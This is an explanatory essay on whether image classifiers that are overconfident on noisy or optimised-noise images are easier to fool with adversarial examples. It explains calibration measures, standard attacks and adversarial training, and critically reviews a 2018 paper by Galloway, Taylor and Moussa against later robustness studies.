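# Overconfidence on noisy images as a sign of vulnerability to adversarial examples

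## Confidence, calibration, noise and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that returns one label for an image from a fixed list, along with a probability for every label. Classifiers have two well-known faults. They tend to report probabilities that are too high, so labels they rate at 95% are wrong much more often than one time in twenty. And someone with access to the network can usually make it return a wrong label by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. In 2018 Galloway, Taylor and Moussa proposed that classifiers which are too confident on noisy images are more likely to be vulnerable to this sort of attack. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what "too confident", "noisy" and "vulnerable" mean, and researchers have measured each in more than one way.

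### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A classifier with three classes might give a photograph logits of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The exponentials of these logits are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The classifier predicts "cat". Its confidence is the largest of the probabilities, 84.4%, and its margin is the gap between the two largest logits, 3 − 1 = 2.

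Confidence and margin usually rise together, but they are not interchangeable, because the margin depends only on the top two classes. If the "truck" logit rises from 0 to 1, the margin is still 2, but the confidence drops to 78.7%. ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, has 1,000 classes. If 999 of them tie for second place, a margin of 2 gives a confidence of just 0.7%. That case is extreme, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing confidences across datasets with different numbers of classes.

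The decision boundary consists of the images at which the two largest logits tie and the margin is zero. If we treat each image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value (3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels), the boundary is the surface that separates images the network classifies as "cat" from those it classifies as "dog". A photograph with a large margin may still lie close to that surface if the logits change steeply on the way there, because the margin is a difference in logits rather than a distance in pixel values. The probabilities alone are therefore not enough to determine how close an image is to the boundary.

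### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that of all the predictions it makes at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Overconfidence is confidence in excess of accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compute by sorting N predictions by confidence and dividing them into K groups, B₁ to B_K. Each group has an accuracy, acc(Bₖ), and an average confidence, conf(Bₖ), and the ECE is the average gap between the two, with larger groups counting for more:

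ECE = Σₖ (|Bₖ| / N) · |acc(Bₖ) − conf(Bₖ)|

Here are ten predictions in two groups, six above 75% confidence and four below.

| Group | Confidences | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.90, 0.84, 0.80 | 3 of 6 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Below 75% | 0.70, 0.62, 0.58, 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30. The lower group is *under*confident, since its accuracy is higher than its average confidence, but it still adds to the ECE because the formula ignores the sign of the gap. Over all ten predictions, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.60, an overconfidence of 0.18. The ECE would also be 0.18 if all ten predictions were in a single group. So a high ECE does not by itself establish overconfidence, and two ECE values are strictly comparable only if they use the same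 grouping.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) defines over-confidence differently, as the average confidence on wrong predictions alone. If the four errors in the example had confidences of 0.96, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.50, this measure would be 0.80, while the plain gap is 0.18. A classifier that always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so its plain gap is zero, but it still scores 0.80 on this measure because its errors have the same confidence as its correct predictions. The plain gap is the better guide to whether a classifier is more confident than its accuracy justifies.

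Grabinski and colleagues also warn that ECE is hard to interpret for a network with an accuracy below 50%. A network that is nearly always wrong, and less confident in its few right answers than in its many errors, can still have a comparatively low ECE. Heavy noise pushes accuracy into that range.

Temperature scaling improves calibration by dividing all the logits by one constant, the temperature. Practitioners usually fit it on images that have no added noise and were not used in training. For example, a temperature of 2 turns the logits 3, 1 and 0 into 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 84.4% to 62.9% but leaves the prediction, "cat", unchanged.

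### What the word "noisy" covers

Grabinski and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as "adding specific but small amounts of noise to the input". This common usage can cause confusion because "noise" also refers to random grain on a photograph and to images that never showed anything. A finding about one of these may not apply to the others.

A *corrupted image* is a natural image that a random or fixed process has altered, with no attacker involved. Gaussian noise, the usual choice, adds an independent random number from a bell curve to every pixel value. Blur, fog, JPEG compression and changes of contrast also count as corruptions. The best-known collection is ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet's evaluation images under many corruptions of increasing strength. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) used it to score 326 models. A corrupted photograph of a cat still shows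 a cat, so the classifier's label can still be marked right or wrong. The noise error rate is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. One can compute it for a single photograph (if 30 of 1,000 noisy copies get the wrong label, the rate is 3%) or for a whole test set.

Calibration error can also be measured on noisy images, but the raw figure includes overconfidence that isn't specific to noise. A network whose logits are too large everywhere will look overconfident on both clean and noisy images, and a single temperature can remove much of the excess from both. To compute the *rescaled noise calibration error*, one fits the temperature on clean images, applies it to the logits for noisy images, and computes the ECE on those. This comes closer to measuring the miscalibration caused by noise.

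A *fooling image* starts as random noise. An optimiser adjusts the pixels until the network assigns the image to some class with high confidence, although a person sees no such object in it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made such images well known in 2015. The network has to return one of its classes and none of them applies, so accuracy and calibration are undefined unless every prediction counts as an error. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, add that training teaches a classifier to tell classes of object apart, but not necessarily to tell objects from arbitrary non-objects. In their view, confidence in a meaningless pattern does expose a difference between networks and people, but it is a less direct test of where the boundaries between classes are.

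In a 2020 experiment, Golan and colleagues searched for images on which two networks disagree. When both networks had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, the resulting images were often unrecognisable to people, much like fooling images. Resistance to small changes in photographs evidently does not guarantee that a network will sensibly classify images with no recognisable content.

An *adversarial example* is a natural image, typically one that the network classifies correctly, that an attacker has changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Like a corrupted image, it still has a right answer, and the change may look like the same faint grain. Random noise, however, moves the image in a random direction, and the noise error rate measures how often this causes an error. An attacker needs only one direction that causes an error, and searches for it.

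### How researchers score an attack

Any classifier will fail if the attacker may change the image without limit, so every test limits the change. The most common limit, written L∞, caps the change to each pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual cap is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each one by at most 8. For ImageNet, the usual cap is 4/255. The other common limit, L2, caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, for instance at 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who uses the full 8/255 on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times what an L2 limit of 0.5 allows.

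The *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, is the simplest standard attack. It uses the loss L, the quantity that training drives down, which is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability. The attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small increase in each pixel value, and then moves every value by the full limit ε in whichever direction makes the loss grow:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

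The attack changes a pixel value of 120 to 128 if an increase would raise the loss, and to 112 if a decrease would. It makes the whole change in one step, so it relies on the slopes at the original image, which often don't predict the loss well over that distance.

*Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. After each step, it recomputes the slopes and moves any pixel value that has passed the limit back within it. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated robustness testing tool, uses 100 steps of about 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. Four steps in the same direction would reach the limit, and the rest let the attack correct its direction.

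PGD can fail to fool a vulnerable classifier because the step size is badly chosen or the network's gradients are uninformative. *AutoAttack* guards against this by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One of these raises the ordinary loss, and the other targets particular wrong classes using a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so it doesn't need gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

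Results in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) illustrate why it is worth running all four attacks in AutoAttack, since one alone can make a defenceless network look robust. On a face recognition task, an undefended network's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0% under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 0.031, about 8/255. The same network with a privacy defence called MID had 95.0% accuracy on clean images and 88.8% under the Square attack alone. Its accuracy fell to 16.9% under FAB, 0.9% under each of the two PGD versions, and 0% under all four attacks together.

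*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack with a stated limit. The figure depends on both. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network scores 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, at the same limit of 8/255. The size of the gap varies between networks. Among the ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used, a ResNet-101 fell from 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD to 42.2% under AutoAttack, while a Swin-L, a larger network of a newer design, fell only from 63.9% to 62.3%. (These figures come from 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points.) The choice of attack may matter less for broad comparisons. Hesse and colleagues combined FGSM and PGD in their survey and reached very similar conclusions with AutoAttack. Hesse and colleagues also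 divide robust accuracy by accuracy on clean images, which would turn the ResNet-101's 42.2% under AutoAttack into 59%, so it helps to check which of the two measures a source reports.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is always an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists within the limit, but an attack can fail even when such a change exists.

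*Boundary distance* is the size of the smallest change to an image that alters the predicted class, so it doesn't require a fixed limit. Qin and colleagues measure it by running the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for small changes that alter the class, and taking the Euclidean length of the change it finds. The true distance may be shorter if the attack missed a smaller change. Each image has its own boundary distance, and with a perfect attack, robust accuracy at a given limit would be the share of test images that the classifier gets right and whose boundary distance exceeds that limit.

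Suppose a network classifies five photographs correctly, at distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2 from the decision boundary. Its robust accuracy is 80% at a perturbation limit of 0.2 and 40% at a limit of 0.5. A second network that classifies all five correctly at a distance of 0.45 scores 100% at the smaller limit and 0% at the larger. Which network is "easier to fool" therefore depends on the limit chosen, which is a reason to report distances, or results at several limits, wherever possible.

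### Adversarial training and the current state of robustness

The main defence is *adversarial training*, which trains a network on adversarial examples that the training program generates against it as it learns. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, state it as an optimisation problem with one problem inside another:

min over θ of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

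Here θ is the network's parameters, f_θ is the network and δ is the change to the image. In the inner problem, an attacker finds, for each training image x with label y, the change within the limit that raises the loss most. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the altered images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice a few steps of PGD are used to approximate the solution. For example, the four classifiers in the study by Reznik and colleagues were trained with three-step PGD. Even with this approximation, Wang and colleagues cite estimates that the method takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

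RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench catalogue in July 2026. The best CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. At an L2 limit of 0.5, the best robust accuracy is 87.28%. The best ImageNet model reaches 62.12% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 4/255 and 78.80% accuracy on clean images. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

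All three come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took adversarially trained networks and inserted an extra step before each activation function. The step replaces any internal value near its training-set average with the average itself, so that small disturbances do not get through. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, so most of the robustness was there before the step was added. Some of the gain may not be real, because flattening small variations also flattens the slopes that gradient attacks follow. AutoAttack includes Square partly for that reason, but Square is weaker than a good gradient attack, and the face-recognition results above are a reason not to rely on it.

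The leaderboard understates what is possible on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion web images and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, on the 5,000-image subset that RobustBench uses. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, reports 71.54% under AutoAttack, but its abstract does not give the perturbation limit. Even if the limit is the same, the half-point difference is less than one standard error on a test of 5,000 images. The best established figures in 2026 are therefore about 75% at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and about 71% at 4/255 for ImageNet, compared with close to zero for networks without a defence.

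The CIFAR-10 figure may somewhat overstate the field's progress. Many of the top models were trained on huge sets of synthetic images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether those images resemble the benchmark's test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both under L∞ limits. If a robust network has lower confidence than an ordinary one, part of the difference may therefore match its lower accuracy, and only the rest could count as a reduction in overconfidence.

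## The 2018 claim that overconfident models are easier to fool

Classifiers often assign high confidence to the wrong labels they give adversarial examples. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) proposed that a network that is overconfident to begin with "is more likely to be vulnerable to adversarial examples". If so, an engineer could identify a vulnerable classifier from its confidence on noisy images, before anyone attacks it and without having to guess which attack would come.

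Galloway and colleagues attributed this to networks having grown much faster than the datasets they learn from. They recommended small networks with strong *regularisation*, meaning any restriction on what a network can learn. They relied mainly on *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters during training, and on low precision, which stores each parameter in a few bits instead of the usual 32.

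### Empty space and spare capacity

The argument starts from the fact that a dataset covers very little of the space of possible images. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only be fully on or fully off, the number of possible images would have 925 digits, and the dataset has only 60,000 photographs. Training lowers the loss on the training images but doesn't directly constrain what the network does on others. That depends on the network's *capacity*, the range of functions it can represent. A network with more capacity than it needs can fit the same photographs in many ways, which may differ greatly on other images.

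A toy example shows how this freedom could produce both overconfidence and fragility. Suppose two numbers describe each image, with all the cats at (−1, 0) and all the dogs at (1, 0). A vertical boundary through the origin separates them at a distance of 1 from each. A boundary through the origin tilted to 6° from the horizontal also separates them, but at a distance of just 0.10. Suppose also that a linear classifier is scaled so that its margin on a cat is 2, and that it is given an image at (0, 10), far from all the training data. With the vertical boundary, this image lies on the boundary and each class gets 50%. With the tilted boundary, the image's margin is 95 times a cat's, and the confidence is almost 100%. The tilt that brings the boundary close to the training images therefore also makes the classifier overconfident on an image unlike any of them.

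Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that real networks have boundaries tilted in this way, and Galloway and colleagues build on their work. On this account, training leaves the boundary free to vary where there are no training images, and this leads to both overconfidence and errors close to real images. High test accuracy doesn't rule out these problems, because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and leave the same regions empty.

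Galloway and colleagues illustrate the idea with two concentric circles. They removed two opposite quarters of the circles from the training data, then trained small networks to tell which circle a point was on. In the missing quarters, the boundary of a full-precision network flattened, while the boundary of a network with 1-bit weights stayed round.

The main competing explanation at the time, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), was that many tiny changes can add up, even in a model with no spare capacity. If a score depends on n pixel values with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the score by εmn. With 3,072 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a limit of 8/255, the shift is 0.96, although no single change is noticeable. Galloway and colleagues, following Tanay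 and Griffin, reply that the score itself also grows with the number of pixels, so a larger image does not automatically make the attack stronger relative to the score. This is a fair reply to the argument from image size, but it doesn't explain why linear classifiers, which have very little capacity, are also vulnerable.

### Why different networks share their errors

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which researchers call *transfer*. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a deep network and a shallow linear one on MNIST, a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. When both misclassified an adversarial example made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 11% if they had guessed among the nine wrong digits. Overfitting in the traditional sense would lead us to expect much less agreement, because an overfitted network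 has learnt chance features of its own training sample, and separately trained networks ought to learn different ones.

Galloway and colleagues reply that overfitting need not be random. Oversized networks trained on the same dataset with the same procedure have the same gaps in their data and may well fill them in the same way. If so, networks trained on different data should share fewer errors.

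Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already run a suitable experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, trained two networks of different shapes on one half, and trained a third on the other. They then scaled up the adversarial changes made for each network to a common size and tried them on the other two. The changes caused errors on 96% to 98% of test images when transferred between the networks trained on the same half, and on 22% to 50% when transferred between networks trained on different halves. Random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3%. The contrast was weaker when the changes were left at their original, smaller size, with error rates of 6% and 26% for networks trained on the same half and 5% to 8% for networks trained on different halves.

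The training sample matters, and at the larger size it matters more than the shape of the network, as predicted in the reply. But networks with no training image in common still share many errors. Galloway and colleagues could say that both halves of the training data come from one source and leave the same regions empty. That would stretch "overfitting" beyond its usual meaning, because these shared errors don't depend on which images were in the sample.

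Overfitting in the usual sense seems to make adversarial examples less transferable. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020), transfer peaked partway through fine-tuning the network used to make the examples and then declined, and the paper attributes the decline to overfitting. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) likewise found that transfer depends on the complexity of the network used to make the examples, and on how vulnerable the target is to begin with. Transfer also doesn't require spare capacity. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) derived conditions on the data that are sufficient for transfer between simple models. Transfer is therefore compatible with the capacity explanation but gives it little support.

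### Regularised and adversarially trained networks under attack

The leading defence in early 2018 was adversarial training with PGD. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network that reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.3, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD with a limit of 8/255. They released both networks for others to attack.

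Galloway and colleagues attacked the defended networks by adding one constant to every pixel value, which mostly changes the brightness of the background. A person can easily read a digit on a grey background, but the defended networks were more sensitive to the shift than undefended or well-regularised ones. This may be because the first layer of the MNIST network did little more than scale each pixel value and compare it with a fixed threshold. Of its 32 filters, 29 were approximately zero, and each of the other three had a single non-zero element. Such a layer works well against small changes to a black-and-white digit but badly when the whole background moves towards the threshold. The test included shifts beyond the 0.3 limit used in training, so it shows how narrow the protection can be, but it doesn't involve confidence.

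To test regularisation more cleanly, Galloway and colleagues used a much simpler task, telling threes from sevens with logistic regression, a linear classifier with one weight per pixel. They stored the weights at precisions from 1 to 32 bits, and in most cases initialised them to the average image of a three minus the average image of a seven. They attacked the classifier with FGSM, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. This attack is exact for a linear classifier, because the slopes are the same everywhere and a single step gives the worst possible change within the limit.

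| Weights | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit, random start | ordinary | 96.7% | 34.0% |
| 2-bit | ordinary | 94.7% | 52.2% |
| 3-bit | ordinary | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 3-bit | adversarial | 97.0% | 18.8% |
| 5-bit | ordinary | 95.8% | 82.8% |
| 8-bit | ordinary | 95.8% | 84.8% |
| 32-bit | none | 94.8% | 80.1% |
| 32-bit | ordinary | 95.0% | 81.1% |
| 32-bit | adversarial | 96.7% | 82.3% |

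The classifier with the best accuracy on clean images, 97.0%, was the easiest to fool, with 18.8% accuracy under attack. The hardest to fool scored 95.8% on clean images and 84.8% under attack. Galloway and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier has learnt its task, and suggest stopping training on this task at about 5% error.

But the two classifiers differ in both precision and training. The fragile one was a 3-bit classifier with adversarial training, and the sturdy one was an 8-bit classifier without it. A 3-bit classifier without adversarial training kept 73.8% accuracy under attack, so most of the fragile classifier's loss of accuracy came from combining adversarial training with 3-bit weights. At 32 bits, adversarial training helped slightly. The resulting classifier had 96.7% accuracy on clean images and 82.3% under attack, so a classifier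 can evidently be accurate without being fragile.

The table also fits poorly with the view that less capacity is safer. Among the classifiers with ordinary training, accuracy under attack rises with precision from 1 bit to 8, then drops by 3.7 points at 32 bits. The starting weights already score 80.1% with no training. Good starting weights helped more here than any restriction on capacity. The paper doesn't report confidences for these classifiers, so we can't tell whether the fragile ones were overconfident.

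Galloway and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on ImageNet at eleven combinations of precision. Error on clean images rose from 38.8% at full precision to 59.6% with 1-bit weights and activations. Under FGSM at 8/255, every version had between 98.7% and 99.1% error. They suggest that the full-precision network loses its extra accuracy under attack because that accuracy was never real generalisation. This is hard to infer from these numbers, because differences in robustness are hard to see when every network is wrong about 99% of the time, and a network that starts at 60% accuracy must lose more points to get there than one that starts at 40%. Differences are easier to see when an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's first five choices. By that measure, the lowest precision did slightly worse, with 93.7% to 94.2% error at 8/255, against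 90.7% at full precision.

The method also did not carry over easily to large networks. When Galloway and colleagues retrained Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network with 10 to 100 times its usual weight decay, its accuracy on clean images did not exceed 30%.

### Whether spare capacity is a liability

Regularisation did better in an older experiment. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear MNIST classifiers with increasing weight decay and measured the average change needed to make each one fail on every training image. The change grew from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, so the classifier with the most decay was more than twice as hard to fool, but test error also rose from 7.4% to 20%. Two small neural networks in the same experiment had roughly 11 and 25 times as many weights as the linear classifiers, and test errors of only about 1.6%. They needed changes of 0.058 and 0.065, about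 the same as the linear classifier with the least decay, so size made hardly any difference to how easily the classifiers were fooled in this comparison.

The amount of training data is the other half of the capacity explanation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, suspected that their MNIST network was easy to fool because it had only 60,000 training images to learn from. So they repeated the search for fooling images on an ImageNet network with 1.3 million. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps whichever gain confidence. When it altered pixels one by one, median confidence was 99.99% on MNIST within 200 rounds, but only 21.59% on ImageNet after 20,000. That looked like good news for bigger datasets until they let the algorithm evolve regular patterns instead of individual pixels. Median confidence on ImageNet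 then reached 88.11%, and many unrecognisable images passed 99.99%. More data had made one search harder without closing off the region it was searching for. (ImageNet's larger number of classes may also have kept confidence down.)

Mądry and colleagues hold the opposite view of capacity. A simple boundary may be enough to separate photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but a robust classifier must also keep every image within the attack limit of each photograph on the right side, which takes a more complicated boundary. They trained a series of MNIST networks, each twice the size of the last, starting with one that had two filters in its first layer. The smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks reached a lower loss on adversarial examples. Even with ordinary training, extra capacity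 gave some protection against one-step attacks.

Galloway and colleagues object that the defended MNIST network can hardly have needed the capacity, because it left nearly all of its first layer unused. But they also observed that the later layers used their filters more evenly, which weakens the objection.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of training. Ordinary training doesn't need extra capacity once the network fits the photographs, so that capacity may well do harm elsewhere, whereas adversarial training can use it. Work since 2018, including Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter ImageNet network, mostly favours large networks for adversarial training. *GRAPE* (2026), which grows networks during adversarial training, gives a similar summary of the evidence: larger models often do better, especially with large-scale data, but extra parameters don't always help,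 and shrinking the last stage of a network can improve robustness.

Theorists haven't settled the matter either. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need more parameters than fitting the data requires. But *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), which studies a simplified mathematical model of very wide networks, cites a proof by Hao and Zhang that overfitting can make adversarial error grow without limit. It adds that their assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model, and it treats the effect of overfitting on robustness as an open question. Galloway and colleagues' claim that "extraneous capacity is a liability" is too strong as a general rule.

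### Confidence on fooling images

Overconfidence could be a reliable sign of vulnerability even if the explanation from capacity is wrong. The evidence for this link comes from fooling images, which Galloway and colleagues made with 100 steps of gradient ascent, each in the direction that raises the probability of a chosen class. They reasoned that a robust network should either keep its confidence low or become confident only once the noise has turned into a recognisable picture of the class.

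| Network | Confidence on fooling images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 100% | not given |
| MNIST, adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues | 100% | 89.3% |
| MNIST, small, 1-bit | 45.6% to 78.0% | not given |
| MNIST, small, full precision, strong weight decay | 35.2% to 52.2% | not given |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 100% | not given |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues | 100% | 45.8% |
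| CIFAR-10, small, weight decay and adversarial training | 28.6% to 53.6% | about 40% |

The small networks did well by both standards, with confidence well below 100% and noise that turned into plausible pen strokes on MNIST. Galloway and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an easy case because Tramèr and colleagues had found that its adversarial examples span only about 25 dimensions, so regularisation has a comparatively small space from which to remove them. On the large networks, the images reached 100% confidence and mostly stayed unrecognisable, although a 3, a 4 and a 7 were almost legible on one of the defended networks.

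The last column is a problem for the claim, because the networks of Mądry and colleagues were the most robust available and yet were just as confident on fooling images as undefended networks were. Grabinski and colleagues later found that adversarially trained networks were significantly less overconfident than ordinary ones on clean images, so lower overconfidence on photographs evidently doesn't rule out high confidence on optimised noise. The CIFAR-10 networks contradict the claim if it means that higher confidence on fooling images goes with lower robust accuracy. The network with 100% confidence had 45.8% robust accuracy, while the less confident one had about 40%.

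Galloway and colleagues prefer to measure the share of accuracy that survives an attack. Their small CIFAR-10 network had 56% accuracy on clean images and kept 72% of it under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. The larger network had 87.3% accuracy and kept 52% of it. The small network's result is impressive because it has only 1.5% as many parameters. But this measure makes weak classifiers look more robust than they are. A classifier that labels every image "frog" is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and keeps all of that accuracy under any attack.

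They could also reply that the Mądry networks are vulnerable to changes other than small L∞ ones, and that the brightness shift proves it. This reading rescues the claim, but every network fails under some change, so a prediction of vulnerability is informative only if it specifies the changes in advance.

The small CIFAR-10 network is also weak support because Galloway and colleagues had trained it adversarially, with 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.3, almost ten times the limit they tested it with. They present weight decay as an alternative to adversarial training, but they used the two together on this network, the only one that had both low confidence on fooling images and a measured resistance to PGD. Its resistance may have come from the adversarial training, the weight decay, its small size or some combination. Galloway's group returned to weight decay in a later study.

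The title and abstract claim more than fooling images can show. The "noisy images" in this paper are images that began as noise. Galloway and colleagues never measured confidence on photographs with noise added, and they did not report calibration error for any kind of image. The confidences in the table are the highest an optimiser found by using the network's gradients in much the same way as PGD does. This search may still reveal something that PGD misses, but it is itself an attack, so an engineer can't use it as a sign of vulnerability before running one.

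Confidence on plain noise would come closer to that, and Goodfellow and colleagues had measured it on three kinds of MNIST classifier. They gave each classifier 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted how often it assigned some digit a probability above 50%. They also attacked each classifier using FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.25.

| Classifier | Noise images rated above 50% | Errors under FGSM |
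|---|---|---|
| RBF network | 0% | 55.4% |
| Linear softmax classifier | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Deep maxout network | 98.35% | 89.4% |

An RBF network responds to how close an image is to a stored template, so its confidence falls far from the data. It was the least confident on noise and the hardest to fool, as Galloway and colleagues would expect. But the linear classifier, which had far less capacity than the deep network and was much less confident on noise, was easier to fool and failed on almost every attacked image. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that low capacity does not by itself prevent confident predictions, because the logits of a linear model keep growing with distance from the boundary. A comparison of three classifiers under a one-step attack can't settle much, but it does show that a classifier can be less confident on noise than another and still be easier to fool.

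Confidence on plain noise is also easy to remove. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it no longer gave any digit more than 50% confidence on Gaussian noise, without reducing its accuracy on clean images. A single gradient step applied to the noise still produced images that fooled the network, so a test on plain noise alone would have missed this weakness.

### How far noise must move before a network is confident

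Gradient ascent took every large network in the 2018 tests to 100% confidence, so the final confidence could not distinguish between them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) makes a similar argument about empty space with a finer measure. For each class, it considers the region of all images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. It argues that the larger this region is, the closer any given photograph must be to it, and the easier it is to alter a picture of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat.

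To sample the region, they start from random noise and run gradient ascent until confidence passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the resulting images occupy using the *participation ratio*:

d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

The λⱼ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. d is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and D if it is spread equally over D directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give d = 36/18 = 2.

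A simple model shows why the number of dimensions should matter. Take two points at random in a space of D dimensions, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. The expected squared difference between them is 1/6 per dimension, which comes to 512 for the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. If one point is the centre of a region that extends far in d of those dimensions, the distance to the region comes only from the remaining D − d, so the expected squared distance is about (D − d)/6. For a region of 20 dimensions that is 509, and for one of 3,060 it is 2. (The full formula has a second term, for points that lie beyond the ends of the region.)

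Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks. On an undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the region for a class had about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of that class. On the most robust networks, the region had about 250 dimensions. Robust accuracy rose as the number of dimensions fell, and the squared distance that noise had to travel rose from near zero to about 600. The trends were the same on ImageNet.

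Nearly all the robust networks still reached 90% confidence on optimised noise for every class, and the optimisation failed for only two of the 180 combinations of network and class. Yet robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test photographs they classify correctly. So the 2018 finding that adversarially trained networks can be highly confident about fooling images holds up. Fragile and robust networks differ in how much the noise has to change first, and sometimes in what it changes into. The images for horse, dog and deer became recognisable on a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, but none did on one with 43.21%. Turning noise into a recognisable image is close to the second of the two responses that Galloway and colleagues thought acceptable.

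This is better evidence than anything in the 2018 paper, but it is weaker than it first appears. The measures of dimension and distance are not independent. Random noise already fills nearly all 3,072 dimensions, so if a tiny change makes a network confident, the resulting images are still almost pure noise and must appear to have about 3,060 dimensions. The distances are also much larger than those in the attacks. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can make a change of squared length 3 at most, which is enough to fool even the most robust of these networks on more than a quarter of test images. Reaching the regions with the fewest dimensions from noise takes about 200 times that squared distance. And 90% confidence is much harder to reach for a network that averages 65% on photographs it gets right than for one that averages 95%. Some of the extra distance may reflect smaller logits everywhere,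 which would make a network look less confident without moving its decision boundary.

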